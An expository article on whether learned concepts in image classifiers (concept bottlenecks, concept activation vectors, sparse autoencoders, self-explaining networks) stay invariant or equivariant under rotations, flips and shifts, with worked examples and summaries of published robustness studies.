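# Stability and Invariance of Learned Concepts under Image Transformations

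## Concepts in image models and what a transformation does to them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "fire engine". People who have to act on the label often want a reason for it. A saliency map, one common kind of explanation, colours each pixel according to how strongly the output depends on it. A concept-based explanation instead uses properties that a person could name, such as "red" or "wheel".

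A saliency map for a photograph of a fire engine might highlight the side panel without showing whether the panel's colour, shape or lettering mattered. A concept-based explanation might instead show that "red" is strongly present and pushed the decision towards "fire engine", while "wheel" is present but pushed it only a little. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested widely used image classifiers for such concepts and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

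The argument for explaining image models through concepts is that the models compute with pixel values, while people do not think in pixels. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) adds that explanations built from raw pixels tend to be noisy and hard to analyse. It gives the example of a doctor looking for a tumour, who attends to how rugged or elongated the tissue is. For tissue slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists necrosis and dividing cells among the structures that a pathologist would recognise and could therefore audit.

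*Concept Retrieval* (2025) points out that computer vision uses the word "concept" in several senses. In explanation, a concept is a property that a person can name or recognise and that a model represents by a number or by a direction in its activations. Activations are the numbers that a layer's units output for an image. A layer of 500 units gives 500 numbers, which define a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. The concept score is a number that measures how strongly the concept is present in an image.

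Researchers disagree about whether networks contain such concepts at all. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual units in InceptionV1, a network trained on photographs. They report edge and curve detectors in early layers, wheel detectors in later ones, and a car detector that combines wheels with windows. They also report a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no property common to all three. This unit shows the risk of attaching one name to one unit, and is part of the reason researchers have looked for concepts in other ways.

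### Four places to find a learned concept

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built concepts into the model from the start. Their self-explaining network generalises linear regression, which people can read because each input has one weight and the contributions simply add up. A concept encoder, written h, first turns the image x into a short list of concept scores. A second part of the network then gives each concept a relevance, written θ, which may differ from image to image, and the output is

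f(x) = θ1(x)h1(x) + … + θk(x)hk(x).

With invented numbers, a "red" score of 0.8 and a relevance of 2 contribute 1.6 to "fire engine", and a "wheel" score of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5 contribute 0.45. If relevances could vary without limit, the model would be as opaque as any other deep network, so the training also rewards local stability, which limits how much an explanation changes when its input changes slightly. The encoder learns the concepts without labels, as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the other half must rebuild the image from the scores. A person works out what a concept means by looking at the training images that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, but that name is a reader's guess from a handful of examples.

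A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict these concepts from an image, and then to predict the final answer from the concepts alone. They used 10 clinical concepts for knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 112 attributes for photographs of 200 bird species, such as wing colour. Because the answer depends on the image only through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that a bone spur is an artifact can correct that one score, and the model will recompute the grade from it. The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on the birds, misclassifying 19.9% against 17.5%, and slightly more accurate on the X-rays.

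Concept labels are expensive, and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that very few real datasets have them, which makes bottleneck models hard to train and evaluate. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a way around this problem, in which the language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class and image features are then aligned with those phrases automatically. Even hand-made labels can be coarser than they look. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so a crow is labelled "black wings" even in a photograph that hides its wings.

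A probe leaves the finished network as it is. Kim and colleagues collect example images of a concept, say striped things, together with a set of random images, and pass both through the network. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart at some layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV), and an image scores high on the concept when its activations point the same way. To find out whether the concept matters for a class, they nudge the activations a tiny step along the CAV and see whether the class score rises:

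S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · v,

where v is the CAV. The share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive summarises the result for the whole class. Any set of images yields some vector, even a meaningless one, so they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose share differs reliably from one half.

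Probes remain in wide use. *FastCAV* (2025) computes the vectors faster and again finds red important for fire engines, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the vector as a random quantity because it depends on which images the analyst drew. But a probe can find only what the network has already learned. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, roughly three times the error of the bottleneck models. A probe can also be sensitive to position. A convolutional network scans small filters across the picture, so the probe receives a separate set of numbers for each location. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a CAV can therefore depend on where in the image the concept lies, which means it can fail under a transformation as simple as a shift.

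The sparse autoencoder also works on a finished network, but needs no list of concepts to look for. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied it to vision transformers, networks that cut the image into square patches and compute an activation vector a for each. The autoencoder rewrites a as a much longer list of scores s and then rebuilds a from them:

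s = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc),  â = W_dec s + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, W_dec and the two b's are learned, and the training penalises both the error in â and the total size of the scores, so that most scores are zero for any given patch. Each score multiplies one fixed direction in the activations, and each direction is a candidate concept. With 24,576 directions on the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, one direction responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Stevens and colleagues can also change a score, rebuild the activations and see how the output changes. Because each score belongs to a patch, moving a wheel across the picture moves its score to another patch, and scoring the whole image requires a rule for combining the patch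 scores.

### Transformation groups and orbits

Each of these methods produces a function h that takes an image and returns a list of numbers. We want to know whether and how h(x) changes when we rotate, flip or shift the image x.

The answer is easiest to state for image changes that form a group. Cohen and Welling (2016) give the standard definition in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. A set of changes is a group if carrying out one after another always gives a change in the set, one member leaves the image as it is, and every member has a member that undoes it. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, written C4. A turn of 180 degrees followed by one of 270 is a turn of 450, which is the same as 90, and a turn of 270 undoes a turn of 90.

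The orbit of an image is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. The fire engine's orbit has four members: the engine upright, upside down, standing on its nose, and standing on its tail. A perfectly centred bullseye looks the same after every turn, so its orbit has only one member. Different orbits share no images, so every square image belongs to exactly one orbit.

A quarter turn of a square image is exact because it moves every pixel to a position on the grid without changing its value. In an image of n by n pixels, a clockwise turn moves the pixel in row i and column j to row j and column n − 1 − i, counting from zero. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, chose C4, the group of quarter turns, for their experiments because it involves no interpolation and no damage at the borders. Mirror flips are also exact, and each flip undoes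 itself. Together, the flips and quarter turns form a group of eight transformations.

On an infinite grid, shifts by whole pixels form a group. A real picture has edges, so a one-pixel shift to the right pushes one column out of the frame and leaves an empty one on the left. Theoretical work usually avoids this by using wrap-around shifts, in which whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines its images on a grid that wraps around in this way. These shifts form an exact group, with 50,176 members for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, but they produce some odd pictures, such as a fire engine with its cab at the right edge and its ladder at the left.

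A turn of 30 degrees fails for a different reason. On an ideal plane, the twelve multiples of 30 degrees form a group. On a pixel grid, the pixel one step to the right of the centre should move to a point 0.87 steps across and half a step up, but there is no pixel there, so software has to average neighbouring pixels. The corners of the picture also leave the frame. Turning the image 30 degrees and back therefore leaves it slightly blurred, with parts missing. If a concept score changes after such a turn, the cause may be either the model or the resampling.

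A crop discards pixels and cannot be undone, so it does not belong to any group of transformations. A crop that removes the fire engine's wheels also removes the concept "wheel" from the image. One can still compare scores before and after a crop, but there is no group orbit over which to compare them.

### Invariance and equivariance

A concept encoder h is invariant under a group when

h(gx) = h(x)

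for every image x and every transformation g in the group. In words, the scores stay the same when the image is transformed, so h gives a whole orbit one set of scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a cat: moving the cat one pixel to the right should not change the probability that the picture shows a cat.

Equivariance allows the scores to change, but only in a known way that matches the transformation:

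h(gx) = ρ(g)h(x).

Here ρ(g) is an invertible matrix that acts on the list of scores. The matrices must combine as the transformations do, so the matrix for a half turn equals the matrix for a quarter turn applied twice. If the model outlines the cat instead of just detecting it, the outline should move one pixel when the cat does, and ρ(g) is the matrix that moves it. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves every score unchanged.

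The condition is restrictive because ρ(g) may depend on the transformation but not on the image. Cohen and Welling point out that, as a result, if two images have the same scores, they must still have the same scores as each other after both undergo the same transformation. Finding one pair of images that breaks this rule is enough to show that a function is not equivariant.

### A network with two edge detectors

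A network small enough to work out by hand shows the difference. Detector h1 detects vertical edges by returning the largest difference in brightness between any two horizontally adjacent pixels. Detector h2 detects horizontal edges by doing the same for vertically adjacent pixels. Both ignore which pixel is brighter. The network outputs max(h1, h2), which one can read as the concept "edge".

A quarter turn g makes side-by-side neighbours into upper and lower neighbours, and vice versa, so it exactly swaps the outputs of the two detectors: h1(gx) = h2(x) and h2(gx) = h1(x). For a photograph of a picket fence with h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.2, the pair (h1, h2) alternates between (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) over the orbit of quarter turns.

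| Turn | h1 | h2 | max(h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 270° | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The output is invariant. The pair (h1, h2) is equivariant but not invariant, and ρ for a quarter turn is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two numbers. Applying it twice returns them to their original order, which agrees with the table's row for 180 degrees. That row also depends on the detectors responding equally whichever side of an edge is brighter, since a half turn changes a dark-to-light edge into a light-to-dark one.

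Detector h1 alone is neither invariant, as the table shows, nor equivariant. A blank wall and a level horizon at sea both have h1 = 0. After a quarter turn, the wall still has h1 = 0, but the horizon has become a vertical line and has a high h1. The new value of h1 therefore cannot be computed from the old value alone, because the information needed is in h2.

The same pair of detectors can support concepts that respond differently to rotation. A probe that adds the two scores gets 1.1 for the fence in every position. A probe that subtracts h2 from h1, which is a reasonable detector of "more vertical than horizontal", gets 0.7 for the upright fence and −0.7 after a quarter turn. Both probes read the same equivariant activations, so whether the score changes depends on the probe's direction. An invariant score can also fail to distinguish patterns that are not rotations of each other. The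 maximum, for example, gives the same score to the fence and a chessboard of the same contrast.

Real networks contain larger versions of this arrangement. Cohen and Welling observe that if an ordinary convolutional network learns rotated copies of one filter, the stack of filter outputs is equivariant although the single outputs are not. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found such families in InceptionV1 (*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, 2020), among them curve detectors in ten orientations, and edge and line detectors that repeat after 180 degrees as h1 and h2 do. They also found units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that feed a unit that responds to both, much as the maximum does here. But these families match the definition only approximately, and some are missing rotated copies.

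In the small network, a designer who knew the answer chose both the detectors and the concept. For learned concepts, three questions remain. Should a concept keep its score when the image is transformed, given that "edge" can but "vertical edge" cannot? If it should, how can a network's design or training achieve this? And how can anyone check that a trained model has the property?

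## Stability to small changes, and why it does not cover shifts and rotations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained their self-explaining networks to give similar explanations for similar images. This training does not cover shifts, such as moving a photograph of a fire engine one pixel to the right, for two reasons. The condition they impose limits the relevances but does not constrain the concept scores. It also counts two images as similar when their pixel values are close, and a shift that a person would barely notice can change many pixel values by a large amount.

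### Three demands on an explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable. People can understand an explicit explanation immediately, so the model uses few concepts and shows example images for each. In a faithful explanation, the concepts with high relevance are the ones that drive the output. This is easy to test because the model adds up the concepts' contributions. Setting one relevance to zero removes that concept from the sum, and the drop in the predicted class's probability shows how much the concept mattered. In an ordinary network, an analyst would have to paint over pixels to get a similar effect.

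Stability restricts how the relevances θ(x) may vary. Without this restriction, a model could fix a single concept score at 1 for every image and let θ(x) alone determine the output, which would make it an ordinary black box with only a nominal concept.

The restriction they choose is that θ must be "locally difference bounded" by h. For every image x0 there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

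‖θ(x) − θ(x0)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x0)‖ whenever ‖x − x0‖ < δ.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Within distance δ of x0, the relevances may change at most L times as much as the concept scores do. If L is 2 and the scores of two nearby images differ by 0.1, their relevances may differ by at most 0.2.

A standard Lipschitz condition would bound the change in the coefficients by the change in the pixels. This condition uses the change in the concept scores instead, because a reader treats the model as linear in its concepts and so needs the coefficients to stay stable when the concepts do. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also define a global version, with one L for all pairs of images, but consider it too restrictive for real data. In the local version, δ and L can both differ from one image to the next.

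### From the bound to a training penalty

Checking this inequality for all pairs of nearby images during training would be impractical, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace it with a condition on slopes. Suppose for a moment that the relevances were constants. Then f would be a linear function of the concept scores z = h(x), and each relevance would be the slope of f along one score, or θ = ∇_z f. That slope is hard to control directly, but the chain rule connects it to slopes with respect to the pixels:

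∇_x f = (∇_z f) J_h(x).

J_h(x), the Jacobian of h, is a table with one row per concept and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that concept score changes with that pixel. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇_z f gives a quantity that should be close to zero:

penalty(x) = ‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖.

Software can compute every term in it. Training then minimises the classification error, plus λ times this penalty, plus ξ times the error in rebuilding the image from its concept scores. (The rebuilding term can itself conflict with invariance, since an encoder that ignores an object's orientation cannot rebuild it the right way up.)

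The product rule gives a clearer picture of what the penalty measures. Because f is the sum of the products θi·hi, its slope with respect to the pixels has two parts: the relevances times the slopes of the scores, and the scores times the slopes of the relevances. The penalty subtracts the first part, which leaves

penalty(x) = ‖h1(x)∇θ1(x) + … + hk(x)∇θk(x)‖.

The slopes of the concept scores cancel out of the penalty, so an encoder whose scores change sharply when a few pixels change incurs no penalty as long as the relevances stay constant. The penalty is also weaker than the bound it replaces. If two concepts both have a score of 0.5, and one relevance rises exactly as fast as the other falls, the two terms cancel and the penalty is zero even though the explanation changes.

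### What the stability experiments measured

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take a test image and search its neighbourhood for the image that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

This estimates L in the worst case, so a low value is good. For methods that explain a decision through pixels, the denominator is the change in the pixels. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction; SHAP, which averages the effect of removing parts of the input; and several kinds of saliency map.

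The search for the worst case was more thorough for the paper's own self-explaining network, where it could follow gradients, than for the other methods, where it relied on trial and error, with 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the rest. A weaker search tends to miss the worst case and make a method look more stable than it is, so this difference favoured the other methods. The self-explaining network was still clearly the most stable on all the datasets compared.

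The ratio depends on the scale of the concept scores, which is a weakness. Multiplying all of a network's learned scores by 10 and dividing all its relevances by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged but reduce the ratio by a factor of 100. This problem affects the comparison least on the tables of medical and criminal-justice data, where the network used the raw inputs as its concepts.

The evidence on images comes mainly from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In one example, faint random noise changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but visibly changed the competing methods' explanations. Without the penalty, the self-explaining network also gave variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of a digit. A penalty weight of λ = 0.0002 made the explanations steadier. Accuracy on the test digits fell only slightly, from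 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting. These tests used noise and small worst-case changes, but no shifted or rotated digits.

### Why a rotation escapes the bound

The stability bound allows a rotation to reverse the output of the network with two edge detectors. Turning the picket fence by 90 degrees changes its scores from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9), a distance of 0.99. With L = 2, the relevances may then move by as much as 1.98, even under the strict global version of the bound. Suppose the relevances for the class "fence" are (1, 0) for the upright picture and (0, −1) for the turned one. This change of 1.41 is within the bound, but the output goes from 0.9 to −0.9.

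If the encoder h is already invariant, then h(gx) = h(x) and the right-hand side of the global bound is L times zero, so the relevances cannot change. The scores, the relevances and the output are then all invariant. A global bound therefore extends invariance from the concept scores to the rest of the explanation, but it does not make the scores themselves invariant.

The local bound keeps a concept's relevance stable only across images within distance δ, and a rotated photograph is usually much further away than that. Suppose "wheel" scores 0.9 in all four positions of the fire engine. The local bound still allows its relevance to be 1 near the upright picture and −1 near the upside-down one, so the same wheel could count for "fire engine" in one picture and against it in the other.

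Stability to small changes can sometimes extend to a large change made in many small steps. If a picture rotates smoothly and h stays exactly the same at every angle, the relevances cannot change at any step, so they must be the same at the end as at the start. This argument does not apply to an encoder that is invariant only under quarter turns, because a quarter turn goes directly from one pixel grid to another, without the intermediate angles the argument needs.

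### A stroke moved by one pixel

An obvious repair would be to bound the concept scores too, by requiring that they change at most L times as much as the pixels do:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

This would rule out encoders whose outputs change too much in response to noise. To test it on shifts, consider a black image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, with a vertical white stroke 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, where black is 0 and white is 1.

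If the stroke moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels go from 1 to 0 and another 20 go from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is √40, or about 6.3. If the stroke disappears, only the first 20 pixels change, and the distance is √20, or about 4.5.

| Change to the picture | Pixels changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke moves one pixel sideways | 40 | 6.3 |
| Stroke moves five pixels sideways | 40 | 6.3 |
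| Stroke disappears | 20 | 4.5 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 |

By this measure, the picture without the stroke is closer to the original than the picture with the stroke moved one pixel over. With L = 0.1, a "vertical stroke" score may change by up to 0.63 for the shift and 0.45 for the deletion. Lowering L enough to enforce invariance to the shift would leave the detector nearly unable to detect the stroke. To guarantee that the shift changes the score by no more than 0.1, L must be at most 0.016, and the score can then differ by no more than about 0.07 between a picture with a stroke and a picture without one.

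Whether the shift or the deletion is the larger change depends on the thickness of the stroke. For a three-pixel-wide stroke, a one-pixel shift still changes 40 pixels, a distance of 6.3, while deletion changes 60, a distance of 7.7. The problem is therefore worst for thin structures and fine texture. But even for the thick stroke the two distances are similar, while a person would call the shift trivial and the deletion total. Distance also stops increasing once the old and new positions no longer overlap, so moving a one-pixel-wide stroke by five pixels counts the same as moving it by one.

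Later definitions of stability use the same measure of distance. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, define the "astuteness" of an explanation method as the probability that two inputs from the data, at most a distance r apart, receive explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between them (λ here is a slope, not a penalty weight). They prove that a smooth model is enough to give some explanation methods high astuteness, without any special training of the explanations. If the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, the guarantee for SHAP holds with λ = 2L√d, where d is the number of input values. For the 28 by 28 picture, √d is 28, so the explanation may change by up to 56L times the distance between inputs. If moving the stroke changes the picture by more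 than r, the guarantee does not apply. If r is large enough to include the move, the guarantee allows a larger change in the explanation than it does for deleting the stroke.

### Are concept bottlenecks stable?

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from its concept scores alone, and one can test the stability of both the scores and the label. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that a concept disappears from the explanation, or a false one appears, while the predicted label stays the same. This is possible because many combinations of scores lead to the same label. In their example, the score for a bone spur in a knee X-ray becomes very high although the predicted severity of the disease does not change, so a doctor who trusted the explanation might treat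 a problem that does not exist.

In sequential training, the model learns the concepts, then learns to predict the label from them without changing them. In joint training, it learns both at once. Sinha and colleagues found the concepts of jointly trained models easier to manipulate, and suspect that learning the label at the same time ties the concepts to accidental patterns. Their defence trains the concept encoder alone for the first half of training, then trains the whole model at a slower rate, and includes manipulated images in the training data. They report that this made the scores harder to manipulate on digits, birds and knee X-rays.

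Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared bottleneck models with ordinary convolutional networks on images altered to cause a wrong label. The bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy, especially those trained sequentially. They attribute this to the bottleneck filtering out image variation unrelated to the concepts, which leaves an attacker less variation to exploit.

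Their theory for this is weaker than the experiments. They measure vulnerability by the size of the output's slope with respect to the pixels. In a bottleneck model, this slope is the product of two others, from pixels to concepts and from concepts to label, and they argue that filtering makes the product small. But any network can be split into two stages this way, and the chain rule doesn't keep either slope small. They also argue, correctly, that the concepts carry no more information about the label than the image does, but a function can carry very little information and still be fragile. For example, a detector that outputs 1 when the average brightness exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise carries a single bit, yet a tiny change can flip its output when an image is close to the threshold.

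The two findings are compatible. Sinha and colleagues hold the label fixed and change the concepts, while Rasheed and colleagues try to change the label and count how often they succeed. A model whose labels are hard to change could still have concepts that are easy to change while the label stays the same. The only comparison both make is between sequential and joint training, and both find sequential training more robust.

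Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that such disagreements come from mixing different notions of robustness, which they tried to separate in one experiment. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Inside it they placed a layer that represents named concepts. They could then alter a picture either by adding noise to the latent code or by switching a chosen number of concepts between present and absent and letting the generator finish the picture.

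The latent noise they call "geometric" is not a rotation, a shift or any other transformation from a group. A small step in the latent code might alter a bird's pose, its plumage and the branch behind it at once. The noise often changed the concepts themselves. On birds, the weakest noise changed an average of 0.4 of the 15 concepts, as read off inside the generator, and the strongest changed 4.1. A concept's score should change when the concept in the picture changes, so these results cannot show whether the score stays the same under a change that should not affect it.

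Three measures track the effects. The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts that change inside the generator. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose classifier label changes. Decision function sensitivity is the distance between the bottleneck model's concept scores before and after the change. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck built on top of the same pretrained network, using only generated pictures on which the two initially agreed. They drew five random subsets of 200 pictures and ran both models on each one, so that a difficult subset would affect both equally.

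The table gives the prediction flip rates for CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues also used. Testing nine differences raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so the p-values in the last column are corrected. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Change | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
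| Latent noise 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent noise 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts switched | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The bottleneck model changed its label more often in all nine rows, but never by more than about four percentage points, and only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant after the correction. Even that result is tentative, because the test assumes independent measurements and the five subsets could share pictures. Repeating the evaluation on new subsets also does not show how the two models would compare if they were retrained.

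On RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes and 18 attributes, neither model changed its label in more than 0.02% of cases under latent noise. With ten concepts switched, the ordinary classifier changed its label in 6.2% of cases and the bottleneck model in 6.1%. The ten classes are so distinct that the test could hardly distinguish the models. When Zhang and colleagues added classes that resemble the original ones, the bottleneck model tended to do as well as the ordinary classifier or slightly better under latent noise and mild concept changes. Under deliberate attacks on the bird pictures, the bottleneck model held up better when the attack altered the latent code and worse when it altered the concepts.

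The number of changed concepts poorly predicted how often the label changed. Latent noise of 0.5 changed 3.15 concepts on average and altered the bottleneck model's label 87.8% of the time, while switching five concepts altered it 80.1% of the time. The model's own concept scores moved further under the noise (4.08 against 3.61), which fits the label changes better. These results support testing the stability of concepts and labels separately. They do not settle the disagreement that prompted the study, because Zhang and colleagues added bottlenecks to an already trained network, while the two earlier papers used jointly and sequentially trained models.

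### Finding the same concept vector again

For probes, "stability" often has another meaning: whether an analyst who repeats the extraction gets the same concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues already guarded against vectors that arise by chance. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, turned the question into a measurement. They extracted each vector 15 times from the same network with different starting values and computed

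stability = separability × consistency.

Separability, measured by the F1 score, is how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts. The F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors from different runs. It is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction.

Mikriukov and colleagues varied the network (three classifiers and three object detectors), the layer, the number of training images per concept (from 20 to 80) and the form of the vector. More training images helped, but going beyond 40 to 60 mostly made little difference. They did not test whether an image's scores change when it is shifted or rotated.

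The form of the vector affected stability most. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which records where in the image one filter responded. A full vector has a weight for every channel at every location. Averaging over the locations first leaves one weight per channel, and averaging over the channels leaves one weight per location. In the first layer tested in the object detector YOLOv5, stability was 0.73 with one weight per channel, 0.22 with one weight per location and 0.20 for the full vector.

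They also checked how small changes in the image affect a concept's measured influence on a prediction by comparing the ordinary gradient with one averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image. In every layer tested, the two agreed at least 90% of the time on whether the concept counted for or against the prediction, with more disagreements in early layers. This test again measures stability to noise.

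Repeated runs can find almost exactly the same vector even if it depends entirely on position. In the last layer tested in the classifier ResNet50, the vectors with one weight per location had a consistency of 0.976, compared with 0.869 for one weight per channel and 0.648 for the full vector. But the vectors with one weight per location record only where in the image the network is active, so moving the object would change their scores. They also detected the concept poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.42. The vectors with one weight per channel were also highly stable, but this does not establish that they are invariant. Averaging over locations should make their scores less sensitive to shifts, but measuring by how much requires a test that moves the image and compares the scores, such as the invariance scores of Crabbé and van der Schaar.

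## Should a concept keep its score when the image is rotated?

Comparing an image's concept scores before and after rotation can reveal a fault only if the scores should stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that they should whenever the model's prediction stays the same. Their argument holds for some concepts and models, but not for concepts such as "horizontal stripes", which a quarter turn removes from the image, or for models whose predictions depend on orientation.

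### The argument for invariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar treat a concept explanation as a list of ones and zeros that records which concepts are present in an image. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The model gives the same prediction for an image and its transformed copy.
2. The transformation leaves the content of the image as it was.
3. A faithful explanation agrees with both of these facts.
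4. So the concept scores of the image and its copy should be the same.

They illustrate the idea with a recording of a heartbeat. Shifting the recording in time, with the end wrapped around to the beginning, does not make an abnormal heartbeat normal. If a model assigns both versions the same probability of being abnormal, an explanation that lists an irregular rhythm for only one of them must be wrong. A saliency map should shift with the recording because it marks where the evidence lies, but a list of concepts contains no positions, so it should stay the same.

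Another argument for invariance comes from what concepts mean. A wheel on an overturned fire engine is still a wheel. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about reflection, which changes a photograph but not whether it contains a dog. If a "wheel" score falls when the engine is upside down, the score may be measuring something like "wheel near the bottom of the picture".

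A third argument for keeping the score comes from how people use concepts. In the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, a radiologist can correct a false "bone spur" score by hand. Suppose the same X-ray scores 0.9 for "bone spur" when upright and 0.2 on its side. An audit that counts bone spurs would then depend partly on how technicians oriented the films, and a radiologist's correction for one orientation might be wrong for the other.

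The arguments from meaning and use are about how a good model would behave. Crabbé and van der Schaar's argument is about describing an existing model correctly, so it depends on whether that model's predictions stay the same when the image is rotated.

### Ordinary networks are only partly invariant

People often call convolutional networks insensitive to shifts because these networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) tested this by shifting MNIST digits by up to 10 pixels in each direction and measuring how much the output scores of small digit-reading networks changed. On this measure, a value of 1 meant that the shift changed the output as much as a typical change of digit would.

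Training mattered much more than design. All the networks trained on shifted digits were far less sensitive to shifts than all those trained on centred digits. Even a network with a single convolutional layer, trained on shifted digits, beat a network with two convolutional layers and two pooling layers trained on centred ones. (A pooling layer keeps one number from each small neighbourhood, and many people had credited it with producing the invariance.)

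Large modern image encoders also encode orientation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify the angle between a handwritten character and a rotated copy, using the joined encoder features of the two images. If an encoder were rotation-invariant, both images would have the same features at every angle, and the classifier could do no better than chance, which was 11.1%. Its accuracy was between 78.3% and 93.3% with four widely used encoders, including CLIP. The features as a whole are therefore not invariant, although some concept directions within them might be.

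Rotating an image can also change a model's final output. In an example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3, a model that describes images in words, describes a different scene after the image is rotated.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measured how invariance develops from layer to layer. They recorded a layer's activations for a batch of images before and after a transformation. For each version, they extracted the main patterns in how activity varies across the layer's grid of locations. They then matched patterns from before the transformation with patterns from after it, choosing pairs whose strengths rise and fall together across images and channels. If ri is the correlation within the i-th of m pairs, and wi and vi are the weights that define its two patterns, the scores are

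S_equiv = (r1 + … + rm) / m,

S_inv = (r1·|cos(w1, v1)| + … + rm·|cos(wm, vm)|) / m.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A high equivariance score means that a linear map can recover the original spatial information from the transformed activations. A high invariance score means that the matched patterns also have similar weights, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the spatial features staying aligned.

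They applied the scores to ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on small photographs from 100 classes. They used mild transformations, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image size, and changes of scale of up to 10%. In the deepest layer, the invariance score was about 0.41 when training included such transformations and about 0.28 when it did not. Including them also raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62.

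Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had lower invariance scores. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-18, reached 0.14 at its output end, and EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, reached 0.28. A vision transformer's scores mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 across its layers.

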